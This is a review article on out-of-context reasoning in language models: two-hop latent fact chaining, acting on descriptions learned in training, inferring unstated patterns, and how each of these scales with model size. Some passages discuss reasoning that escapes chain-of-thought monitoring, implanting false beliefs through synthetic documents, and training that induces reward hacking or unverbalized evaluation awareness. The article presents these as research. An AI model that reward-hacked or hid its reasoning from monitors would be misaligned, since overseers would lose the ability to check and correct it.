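# How out-of-context reasoning changes as language models are scaled up

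## What out-of-context reasoning is and what it means to scale a model

A language model does out-of-context reasoning when it reaches a conclusion using knowledge stored in its weights, without the needed facts or the steps of reasoning appearing in the preceding text. Owain Evans, an AI researcher whose group ran many of the early experiments, illustrates this with the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" Swift was born in 1989, and the Spanish novelist Camilo José Cela won that year's prize. If a model answers "Camilo José Cela" immediately, it has presumably combined the two facts internally, since few texts are likely to mention Swift and Cela together. If it first writes that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the 1989 prize, it reaches the answer by in-context reasoning, because once the year is in the text, the model only has to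 recall that year's winner.

Evans argued in a recorded talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2023), that whether out-of-context reasoning grows with model size has practical consequences. If it grows, models could build up new knowledge or plans that nobody can read in their output. If it stays weak, models have to reach new conclusions through written reasoning, which people or other models can monitor.

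### Weights, context and the forward pass

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine this computation. Open models have from under a billion to a few trillion parameters. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model has no separate store of facts, so whatever it can say about Taylor Swift after pretraining comes from its parameters. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, and researchers use it to teach a model facts they have made up. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at a given moment, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far.

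To produce a token, the model runs a forward pass, in which the text, converted to numbers, goes through a stack of layers in a fixed order. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Writing one lets the model run more forward passes than it would if it answered immediately, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced.

Because a model's layers run in a fixed order, it can fail to combine two facts it has stored. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" To answer immediately, the model must get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Earlier work suggests that a given fact is stored mostly in a few neighbouring layers. If the fact about Lennon's wife is in layer 10 and the fact about the song is in layer 20,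 the model has already passed layer 10 by the time it identifies Lennon. If each fact were stored in one place and facts were spread evenly across the layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time.

Evans pointed to another route, in which a model trained on "A implies B" and "B implies C" in separate documents might combine them during training and then retrieve the conclusion "A implies C" when questioned. More layers give a forward pass room for more successive lookups, while conclusions drawn during training depend on what the training text covers and whether combining the statements helps the model predict that text.

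*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) found that large open models combined facts much more reliably when the prompt stated them than when the models had to recall them. It tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning switched off, on questions that join facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, every model answered all the two-fact questions correctly. When the models had to recall the facts, they answered between 37% and 64% correctly, even though the test counted only questions whose individual facts the model could state when asked directly.

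### Four abilities

Out-of-context reasoning covers several abilities, which may not improve together. One is acting on a description. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on statements that a fictitious chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, then asked how Pangolin would reply to an English question. The model succeeds if it replies in German without any instruction or example in the prompt telling it to.

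A model can also infer a pattern that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between known cities and an unknown "City 50337", and the model could then identify the unknown city as Paris.

Language models trained on a fact in only one direction fail to recall it in reverse, though this looks like a much easier task. For example, a model that has learned only "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" cannot say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure. Models reverse the sentence without difficulty when it is in the prompt.

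The Swift question requires chaining facts. Each lookup is a hop, so this is a two-hop question, and the year 1989, which the question never mentions, is the bridge entity that links the hops. The abilities overlap somewhat, since a harder version of the Pangolin test also requires chaining. Its prompt names only the company that makes the chatbot, so the model has to recall which chatbot the company makes before it can act on the description.

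### What grows when a model grows

Scaling a model can involve several changes. People usually quote the parameter count, which developers can increase by adding layers or widening them, but only added layers give a forward pass more sequential steps. Developers separately choose the amount of training text and its variety, meaning how many kinds of sources it includes and how many wordings and settings a given fact appears in. They can also change post-training, the stage after pretraining, which includes instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses) and reasoning training (rewarding chains of thought that end in correct answers). Developers tend to scale up several of these at once, since a larger network usually gets more and better text.

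A series of pretraining runs in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the effects of model size from those of the amount and quality of training text. Each prompt gave three birth years and three statements of the form "born in the same year as", then asked for a birth year that took two hops to find. Random guessing scores 33.3%. Only transformers (the standard architecture) with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also held 500 tokens of background text. According to the paper, even this first sign of two-hop reasoning required 8 billion parameters, a trillion training tokens and one of the best public collections of text. The result does not show which of these was responsible. The larger released models in *ImplicitHop* made no mistakes on two-hop chains from Wikidata when the facts were likewise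 in the prompt. Those models differ in size, training text and post-training, so the contrast does not isolate a cause either.

One way researchers study scaling is a size sweep, which compares models of one family that differ mainly in number of parameters. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) used four Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, because their developers had trained all of them on identical data by the same procedure. If a score rises across such a set, the added parameters are the likely cause. Outside researchers cannot run controlled experiments on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so they have to extrapolate from smaller models. A result for one training recipe also may not hold for another.

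A generation comparison compares successive released models. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of his two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought, while Google's much later Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Part of that gap comes from the prompt, because the Gemini figure includes filler tokens, content-free text (here a count from 1 to 300) that gives the network more positions to compute on. Without them, Gemini scored 46%. Greenblatt also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5. A generation comparison is the better guide to what people can expect from the models they use, but it gives little evidence of why the score changed, because data, training methods and size all changed between releases.

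Correcting for size is also hard, because companies do not publish the parameter counts of their closed models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that estimates from prices and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more, and proposes estimating a model's size from how much obscure factual knowledge it holds. Across 93 models from 19 vendors, the fit between this knowledge and parameter count explained about 91% of the variation. The method is less suited to studying multi-hop questions, because a model that knows more facts will tend to score higher on them anyway. A chart of those scores against sizes estimated from knowledge would partly plot knowledge against itself.

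### The composition rate

The remedy for this last problem is to ask how often a model combines facts that it demonstrably has. A model counts as knowing a fact if it answers a direct question about it correctly. The composition rate is then:

composition rate = (two-hop questions answered correctly whose two facts the model knows) ÷ (all two-hop questions whose two facts the model knows)

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports the compositionality gap, an older term for 100% minus the composition rate, so a gap of 39% means a composition rate of 61%.

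Suppose a model knows each fact 90% of the time, independently of whether it knows the other. It then knows both facts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, which is the most it can score without guesses or shortcuts. If its raw score is 40%, its composition rate is 0.40 ÷ 0.81, or about 49%.

The result depends somewhat on the assumptions. A model that knows one fact about a famous person often knows the other. With the most possible overlap, it knows both facts for 90% of the questions, and the rate falls to 44%. With the least, it knows both for 80%, and the rate is 50%. The model may also answer some questions correctly without knowing both facts. If it did so for 3 in every 100 questions, only 37 correct answers would count toward the rate, which would be 46% under the original assumption of independence. Researchers avoid these adjustments by testing the model on both of the single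 facts behind each question, as Detkov and colleagues did.

This distinction matters for scaling because larger models recall more facts. Across 16 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves by a roughly constant amount each time the parameter count is multiplied by a given factor. Size explained about 79% of the variation. Llama models scored above the trend and Gemma and Qwen models below it, so training and data also affect recall. Because recall improves with size, raw two-hop scores should rise too, even if models get no better at combining facts. The invented figures below illustrate this with the composition rate held at 50%.

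| Model | Knows each fact | Knows both facts | Composition rate | Raw two-hop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 36% | 50% | 18% |
| Medium | 80% | 64% | 50% | 32% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The raw score more than doubles, and all of the gain comes from extra facts.

The composition rate also has weaknesses. It counts every correct answer as composition, even when the model used a shortcut, such as having seen the first and last items of the chain together in training. The questions in the denominator also differ between models, because they depend on which facts each model knows. A small model knows mostly famous facts, while a large one also knows obscure ones, which may be harder to combine. A flat composition rate could therefore hide some real improvement unless researchers also compare the models on questions whose facts they all know.

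Other abilities need a similar correction. Evans noted that a model can only act on a description from its training if it can follow the same description in a prompt, and that this in-context skill also improves with size. For the Pangolin test, one would first want to know how reliably the model answers in German when asked to.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Natural facts are those a model learned in pretraining from ordinary text. They may have appeared in thousands of documents, in many wordings and alongside related facts, which makes them realistic to test with. But it is hard to check whether the answer to a two-hop question also appeared in that text. Synthetic facts avoid this problem because researchers invent them and teach them by fine-tuning, so the model cannot have learned them in pretraining. They may also behave differently from natural facts because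 they are new to the model.

Balesni and colleagues taught models invented spouses and invented birth cities in separate documents. The models could state each fact but answered two-hop questions at chance level unless they wrote out their reasoning, a failure called the two-hop curse. But models could succeed when only one of the facts was synthetic. For example, after fine-tuning on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often immediately name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language by combining the new fact with what it had learned about Python in pretraining.

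Experiments by Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, suggest that learning facts in pretraining is not enough to make them easy to combine. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, and the models recalled up to 97% of single facts correctly. On two-hop questions about people who had never appeared in a two-hop statement during pretraining, the models scored about 1%, at both 124 million and 774 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, and the biographies lack the repetition and variety of real text. Still, the result suggests that natural facts are easier to combine partly because of the other facts they appear with in the training data.

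Tests on natural facts are therefore liable to overstate a model's ability to combine knowledge, because the model can use shortcuts, while tests on synthetic facts are liable to understate it, because the model learned those facts in an artificial way. If a family of models improves with scale on natural facts but not on synthetic ones, both results can be accurate.

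## Acting on a description read only in training

A model can learn that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and still reply in English when a prompt tells it to answer as Pangolin. Two papers from 2023 measured whether larger models are better at acting on such descriptions. Berglund and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with size, but Meinke and Evans, in *Tell, don't show*, found that descriptions had a small influence on models of every size tested, and that this influence grew little between 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

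### The chatbot experiments

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and gave each a task that GPT-3 had already seen in pretraining. Besides Pangolin, they included Aardvark, which gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon, which gives the antonym of an adjective, and Quokka, which answers everything with the sentence "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The other three respectively extract a name from a text, judge whether a text is positive or negative, and answer questions incorrectly. The fine-tuning documents described the chatbots but contained no examples of them performing their tasks. Each test prompt stated that one of the chatbots had received a certain input, and the model had to write the chatbot's reply. The researchers used 100 inputs per chatbot and averaged the accuracy over the seven tasks. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored about 2% before fine-tuning.

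Fine-tuning on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot did not work. The 175-billion-parameter model scored at most 6%, and the researchers attributed the difference from 2% to noise in the automatic marking of one task. They then had ChatGPT write 300 versions of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", because real training text would state the same fact in many ways. After fine-tuning on these paraphrases, the model scored 17%.

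The researchers also invented three more chatbots and supplied descriptions and 50 demonstrations (worked examples of a chatbot doing its task) for each, so that the model could learn that chatbots behave as described. The demonstrations raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 37% when combined with paraphrases, but did not lift accuracy above the 2% baseline without them.

The comparison of model sizes used paraphrases and demonstrations together. GPT-3 models with 0.4, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%. The largest model scored highest with each of the seven prompt formats tested, although its score ranged from 5% to 42%. The pattern was the same on a different set of tasks from a public collection.

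The average hides large differences between the tasks:

| Task | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed sentence (Quokka) | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Give the antonym (Raccoon) | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Give the calling code (Aardvark) | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Judge the sentiment (Narwhal) | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Extract the name (Kakapo) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
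| Reply in German (Pangolin) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer incorrectly (Albatross) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest model's 10% comes almost entirely from Quokka's sentence, which a model can reproduce from memory. The antonym and calling-code tasks account for about 19 of the 27 points between the smallest and largest models. GPT-3 failed Pangolin's task, the paper's running example, at every size with this prompt. Scores do rise with model size, but the rise depends on a few tasks, and a different set of seven could have made it steeper or flatter.

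The evidence from Meta's LLaMA-1 models is weaker. Berglund and colleagues report that accuracy improved with size in this family too, but their per-task results average about 22% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 23% for the one with 13 billion. The larger model was better at repeating Quokka's sentence but worse at antonyms.

Accuracy was much lower in the two-hop version of the test, whose prompt leaves out the chatbot's name. The best score was 9%, from the larger LLaMA-1 model. German replies were an exception, as GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs with one prompt format, even though they never did so in the easier test with its standard prompt. Excluding German replies, scores were close to zero, too low to show how this harder ability changes with model size.

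### Recalling a description and acting on it

A model could fail the chatbot test because it has not learned the description, or because it has learned it but does not use it. To tell these apart, Berglund and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models what each chatbot does, in 50 wordings that the models had not seen in training. Given enough documents, even the smallest model reached the best possible score, though larger models needed fewer documents. The differences in the table therefore come mostly from how well the models act on descriptions they can already state.

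Part of that is in-context skill, which Evans noted a model needs before it can act on a remembered description. To measure this skill, the researchers put the task description in the prompt, after some examples of following unrelated instructions, and tested the same GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models without the chatbot fine-tuning. In-context accuracy also rose with size and was always higher than out-of-context accuracy.

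One way to correct for in-context skill is to divide out-of-context accuracy by in-context accuracy, much as the composition rate corrects for knowledge of single facts. If both accuracies doubled with model size, the ratio would stay the same, and the larger model would be no better at turning remembered descriptions into behaviour. Berglund and colleagues found that the ratio varied across model sizes, and that the lead of in-context accuracy over out-of-context accuracy grew between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They did not estimate how much of the rise in the chatbot scores came from in-context skill, and their results are too noisy to support a good estimate.

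There is also some doubt that the models reasoned without writing anything down. The demonstrations for the extra chatbots included a line of written thought, such as a reminder to respond in French, before the reply. Berglund and colleagues checked ten answers per task and found no such reasoning with the prompts not meant to elicit it. But they accepted answers like "The calling code is +61", where the first words name the task and make the number easier to produce. A researcher who later reran the experiments accepted only the bare "+61", and accuracy fell from 34% to 17%. It recovered almost completely once the prompt included two examples of bare answers. The models could apparently do the task without the extra words but had lacked a cue about the format.

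In the same reruns, unfamiliar tasks were harder. On six invented tasks, such as naming the month of a holiday, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did no better than chance, while a larger model improved on two, probably the easiest. Adding more playful and varied descriptions raised accuracy on the German task from 0% to 20% and helped greatly with calling codes, but did little for most other tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer model that OpenAI had tuned for chat, scored only about 13% under the strict rule, partly because it tended to write out its reasoning. That score is weak evidence about its underlying ability, since the training recipe suited the older models.

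A model that acts on a description only occasionally can come to do so most of the time once training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 model, leaving the Pangolin descriptions out of one copy's training documents. They then trained both by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher numerical reward. The prompts asked for a film review in English, as Pangolin. A reply earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for being in German, which the prompts did not mention. The copy without the descriptions never discovered the German bonus and levelled off at 0.94 points. The other copy was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps.

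### Descriptions that conflict with examples

In the chatbot experiments, no example contradicted the descriptions of Pangolin. Meinke and Evans studied what happens when examples and descriptions conflict. For their size sweep, they fine-tuned models on 300 short profiles of teachers, each giving a country and then a gender. In most of these runs, the gender ratio varied by continent. For instance, 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African ones were women, with the proportions reversed in half of the runs. Other documents stated, in 200 different wordings, that almost all teachers in a particular country were women, or that almost all were men.

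Suppose the statements were about women teachers in Italy. None of the profiles came from Italy, so when the prompt was "Teacher from Italy:", the model could follow the European pattern or the statements. The researchers compared a model trained on profiles and statements with one trained on profiles alone:

effect = ln(odds with statements) − ln(odds without statements)

The odds here are the probability of the gender named in the statements divided by the probability of the other gender. Effects are measured in nats, the unit of log-odds when using natural logarithms, and an effect of zero means that the statements changed nothing. A model that followed the profiles would give the stated gender a probability of 20%, and one that followed the statements would give it about 90%, a difference of about 3.6 nats.

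Both papers used the same four GPT-3 models, so their results can be compared. The last column shows the probability that each effect would produce if the probability from the profiles alone were 20%.

| Parameters | Chatbot accuracy, Berglund and colleagues | Effect of statements, Meinke and Evans | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 10% | 0.31 nats | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 14% | 0.18 nats | 23% |
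| 6.7 billion | 29% | 0.36 nats | 26% |
| 175 billion | 37% | 0.52 nats | 30% |

Increasing the parameter count more than 400-fold added about 0.2 nats to the effect. Even that increase may be noise, because a separate set of four runs put the largest model at 0.69 nats, give or take 0.24. In Llama-2, the effect was 1.46 nats at 7 billion parameters and 0.99 at 13 billion. The effect in the smaller Llama-2 model was almost three times as large as in a GPT-3 model 25 times its size. The two families differ in pretraining data and fine-tuning settings, and either difference could matter more here than parameter count.

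Meinke and Evans also checked whether the models were just associating a country's name with a nearby word such as "female". When the statements used only words like "men" and "women" but the answer still had to be "Male" or "Female", the effect rose steadily with size, from 0.02 nats in the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.35 in the largest. When the prompt gave the capital city instead of the country, the effect was about 0.1 nats in the three smaller models and 0.31 in the largest. But when the statements mentioned only a country's big cities and the prompt named the country, there was no trend with size. These results weakly suggest that larger models depend less on matching words. If so, the main sweep understates the benefit of size. But the evidence is thin because the effects are small and the results are inconsistent.

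The effect was also weak in a more practical case. Meinke and Evans trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 to refuse questions about medical problems, while other training documents stated that chatbots should answer questions about certain body parts. These statements shifted the model by 0.58 nats towards answering. The paper reports that this would raise a 1% probability of answering to 3%, but its own formula gives slightly under 2%.

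### Why the trends differ

The simplest explanation is that the profiles in the teacher experiments competed with the statements. The profiles suggested a different answer, and models of all sizes learned the pattern in them. If larger models learn better from both statements and examples, the two gains could partly cancel. The chatbot experiments had no competing answer, and their demonstrations encouraged the models to follow descriptions.

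The tasks also differ in how much in-context skill can improve the result. Even the smallest GPT-3 model can write "Male" or "Female", so in-context skill can add little in the teacher experiments. There is much more room for improvement on antonyms and calling codes, which produced most of the gain in the chatbot experiments. This fits the view of Berglund and colleagues that part of their trend was in-context skill, and it suggests that a model's tendency to use a description remembered from training grows more slowly with scale than the chatbot scores.

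The two papers also used different measures. An extra nat of log-odds raises a probability of 1% to 2.7%, but a probability of 30% to 54%. If researchers count correct answers, steady growth in log-odds can therefore look like no progress followed by a sudden jump. This may be why antonym accuracy stayed at 0% before rising to 40% and then 70%. Meinke and Evans measured log-odds directly, so they could detect weak effects in small models that an accuracy score would miss. Neither paper applied the other's measure to its own task, so it is unclear how much each of these differences contributes.

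Both sets of results are now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-3 dates from 2020 and OpenAI had already announced plans to retire these versions when Meinke and Evans wrote their paper. They concluded that the lack of a clear trend was no cause for concern at the time, and recommended continued monitoring.

### Synthetic documents and newer models

Researchers have since developed the paraphrasing trick into a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. They choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of varied documents (news articles, textbook pages, academic papers) in which the claim is true, and fine-tune another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 documents per claim, compared with 300 descriptions per chatbot in the earlier work. Most of its experiments used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. One claim was that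 cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model usually acted on the false claim, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge, as with a new law of gravity. Recall and action again differed. With the number of documents held fixed, more varied documents made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect tasks.

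Many of these tests let the model write at length before answering. Once it has written that cakes bake at 450°F, any further reasoning from that fact is in-context. Such tests therefore show that a model can bring up a relevant fact unprompted, which is easier than working out the consequences without writing down its reasoning, as the chatbot test required.

Slocum and colleagues report that the method becomes more effective as models grow, though elsewhere in the paper they say more cautiously that belief depth "remains constant or increases with model scale". This is somewhat surprising, since larger models know more facts and might be expected to resist false ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares two smaller models and shows a less clear pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed unrelated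 beliefs that should have stayed the same. The 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs steadier but updated related ones less reliably. A small model can therefore appear to draw the right consequences when its beliefs are shifting indiscriminately.

Other work is closer to the chatbot experiments because it applies the method to descriptions of the model itself. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training a model on documents about a tendency of Anthropic's Claude to exploit flaws in its reward could make the model do so more or less often, though the documents contained no examples. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-27B on documents meant to make it put a particular marker in its output. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues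 (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model how to behave. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which principles they had read about.

Meinke and Evans found that descriptions had little effect when training examples contradicted them, but Li and colleagues found that descriptions can considerably influence how a model generalizes from examples that fit more than one set of values. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applies the same approach to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the method has been used on a frontier model. None of these studies was designed to measure the effect of model size, so they cannot replace a comparison across sizes.

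Recent evidence suggests a flat or rising trend, but it covers few model sizes, and its measures are not directly comparable with the chatbot scores. Larger models can also still recall a description without acting on it. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models often recalled implanted facts when asked but ignored them in realistic tasks. The work mainly used OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In some experiments, training on documents closer to the task greatly improved recall. For example, the post suggests preparing for a test on TypeScript code with documents about European rules for TypeScript services, because documents about European programming preferences in general might not prompt the model to recall the fact. Apollo's researchers think that mostly smaller models may need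 such close matches, but they did not test this. In a comment on the post, another researcher reported that Nemotron 3 120B, which is similar in size to gpt-oss-120b, did act on such facts when it was trained on the documents before the final fine-tuning. If that result holds up, when a model is trained on a description may matter as much as the model's size.

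## Inferring an unstated pattern from many training examples

In the chatbot and teacher experiments, the training documents stated the rule. *Connecting the Dots* tested whether a model can infer a rule that no document states, when each training example carries only a little evidence for it. The paper calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It matters for safety because developers might delete every document that states a dangerous fact, and the model could still infer the fact from hints in the remaining documents.

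### The unnamed city

The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about each one's distance and direction from known cities. One example might give the distance from City 50337 to Istanbul as 2,300 km, and another the distance to Lima as 10,200 km. Each distance places the renamed city on a circle around a known one, and a person with a map could find Paris by drawing a few circles. But each training example gave the model only one distance.

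The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no example could reveal the answer by naming a nearby city. They also added random errors of up to 200 km to each distance. Each unnamed city appeared in about 5,000 examples, which covered 500 known cities, two kinds of question and five wordings. The model's one hint was a notice at the start of every prompt that a GPS company encodes cities around the world with ID numbers.

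After training, GPT-3.5 estimated distances to new faraway cities with a typical error of 283 km. When the researchers asked which city a number stood for, it gave the correct name 56% of the time without a chain of thought, averaged over ten fine-tuning runs. It could also use the city's identity to answer a multiple-choice question about local food. It gave the correct dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing, although the four wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries. To answer, the model must get from the number to the country and then to a dish.

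Using famous cities made the task easier. When the unnamed city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even if the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers attributed this to a strong preference for well-known cities from pretraining, so the 56% would probably be lower for obscure places.

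### Coins, functions and parity

The other four tasks used computer code or plain numbers. In the coin task, each example showed one flip of one of four coins with meaningless names. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The unfair coins had a bias of 0.7 in half of the runs and 0.8 in the rest. Telling those two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model that can do it must have pooled evidence from over a hundred examples.

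In the functions task, each training example gave the output of a randomly named function for one input. There were 19 functions, such as "divide by 3 and round down". GPT-3.5 then wrote a correct Python definition 43% of the time, against a baseline of 3%, which is how often it gave that definition when asked about a different function. It also did well with constants as large as 883, which makes it less likely that it was just recognising functions common in pretraining. Its success varied between functions. It defined "subtract 1" correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having inferred "add 5", and the researchers were not sure why.

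A model can tell from a name like "City 50337" that there is something to identify. The mixture task removed this cue. Each run used two of five functions, and each example applied one of them to three numbers without naming it or mentioning that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. It was poor at picking the right two functions from a list, but it beat the baseline.

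The parity task had eight hidden variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each training example showed only whether the sum of four to six variables was odd or even, so the model had to combine examples to find any one value. GPT-3.5 gave the correct value a probability of 80% on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The same examples in the prompt

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, putting 10, 100 or 200 training examples in the prompt instead. It scored lower on average than the fine-tuned models in all five tasks. On cities, coins and parity it did no better than the baseline, and going from 10 examples to 200 helped little or not at all. In the chatbot experiments, by contrast, models always did better with the description in the prompt.

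The comparison favours fine-tuning in some ways. A prompt held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used thousands relevant to each question. The researchers also did not let the model write a chain of thought about the examples, and they chose tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. Newer models did better than older ones when given examples in a prompt, but even GPT-4o did worse than the fine-tuned models on the city task.

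The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 probably inferred the pattern during fine-tuning, rather than memorising the examples and working out the pattern only when asked. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could not find the city even with 200 examples in its prompt, so the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have found it from memorised examples in a single forward pass.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same data with the same settings for four of the tasks, leaving out the functions task because of its cost. GPT-4 had the higher average on all four, even though the researchers had chosen the settings using only GPT-3.5. The paper shows these averages only in a chart. The table compares how well the models learned the training examples with how well they answered questions about the underlying pattern.

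| Task | Runs (GPT-3.5, GPT-4) | Training examples | Questions about the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed cities | 10, 5 | GPT-4 better: error of about 180 km, against 280 km | GPT-4 much better |
| Coins | 24, 8 | No improvement | GPT-4 better on the whole, but not at stating the bias |
| Mixture of functions | 20, 10 | No improvement | GPT-4 better |
| Parity | 10, 5 | No improvement | GPT-4 better |

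On the coin tasks, GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 depended on the question. GPT-3.5 could say which way a coin leaned but could not tell a biased coin from a fair one, while GPT-4 did both very well. When asked whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8, both models favoured 0.8, and GPT-4 did no better. Even so, in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 runs and all 8 GPT-4 runs, the probabilities the model gave were enough to identify which bias it had seen in training. That difference is weak evidence that GPT-4 is better, because a model with GPT-3.5's success rate would get 8 out of 8 about half the time. One plausible reason for the weak answers on 0.7 versus 0.8 is that the models had learned the wrong number. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they gave heads a probability of over 90%.

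On three tasks, GPT-4 did no better on the training examples but answered questions about the pattern better. Its advantage on these tasks must come from either forming a more usable version of the pattern or being better at answering the questions. The researchers attribute part of the coin gap to GPT-4's stronger general reasoning. For instance, one coin question asked how much to bet on heads, so the model also had to work out that a larger bet pays when heads is likely. Separating the two explanations would require a test that states the bias in the prompt, like the in-context test for the chatbots.

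A comparison of two models of undisclosed size is weak evidence for an effect of scale, and OpenAI's service may also fine-tune them differently. The paper concludes only that the ability "may improve with scale".

One comparison within a model family used Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on the parity task. Each had ten runs on 384,000 examples, twelve times as many as the GPT models received. Both beat the baseline, but the smaller model was better at stating a variable's value, while the larger one was better at using the value in code, for example to decide which of two words a program would print. This result covers only one task and two sizes, but it is consistent with the idea that size helps a model use an inferred pattern more than it helps the model infer one.

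### Inference during training and in a forward pass

To answer a two-hop question immediately, a model must do both lookups in a single forward pass. With the unnamed city, much of the inference happens during training. Each example adjusts the weights to better predict one distance. Pretraining has already taught the model roughly where Paris is, so a change that makes "City 50337" behave like "Paris" inside the network improves the predictions for all 500 known cities at once. Memorising each distance separately would take many more changes. Over thousands of small updates, the model therefore tends to learn to treat City 50337 as Paris, and it then needs only one lookup to name the city.

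There is some evidence that the learned change can be this simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. They found that in many published cases the add-on in effect adds a steering vector, a set of numbers that is the same for every input and pushes the network's internal state towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly also produced out-of-context reasoning. But a constant vector cannot by itself distinguish five unnamed cities, so a model that learns several patterns at once presumably needs something more.

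The functions task shows the difference between the two kinds of inference within one model. GPT-3.5 picked the correct description of a function from five options 74% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When it had to apply one inferred function to the output of another, it was right only 23% of the time, against a baseline of 8%, even though the researchers had trained it on combinations of other functions because the task was otherwise too hard. The model could learn what each function did during training, but it still had to combine two of them and do the arithmetic in one forward pass.

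If this account is right, scaling could affect the two abilities differently. Extra layers would matter most for chaining facts. Inferring a pattern would depend more on whether the model already has a suitable concept, how many examples it sees, and how consistent those examples are. Larger models know more places and functions, so they might get better at inferring patterns even if they got no better at chaining facts. None of these experiments tests that prediction directly.

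### Traits inferred from narrow training data

The unstated pattern can also be a trait of the model itself. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats a model's ability to describe the behaviour it is learning as the same kind of inference. For example, a model fine-tuned to prefer risky financial choices, on data that never mention risk, will describe itself as risk-loving. This shows that the ability exists but not how it depends on model size.

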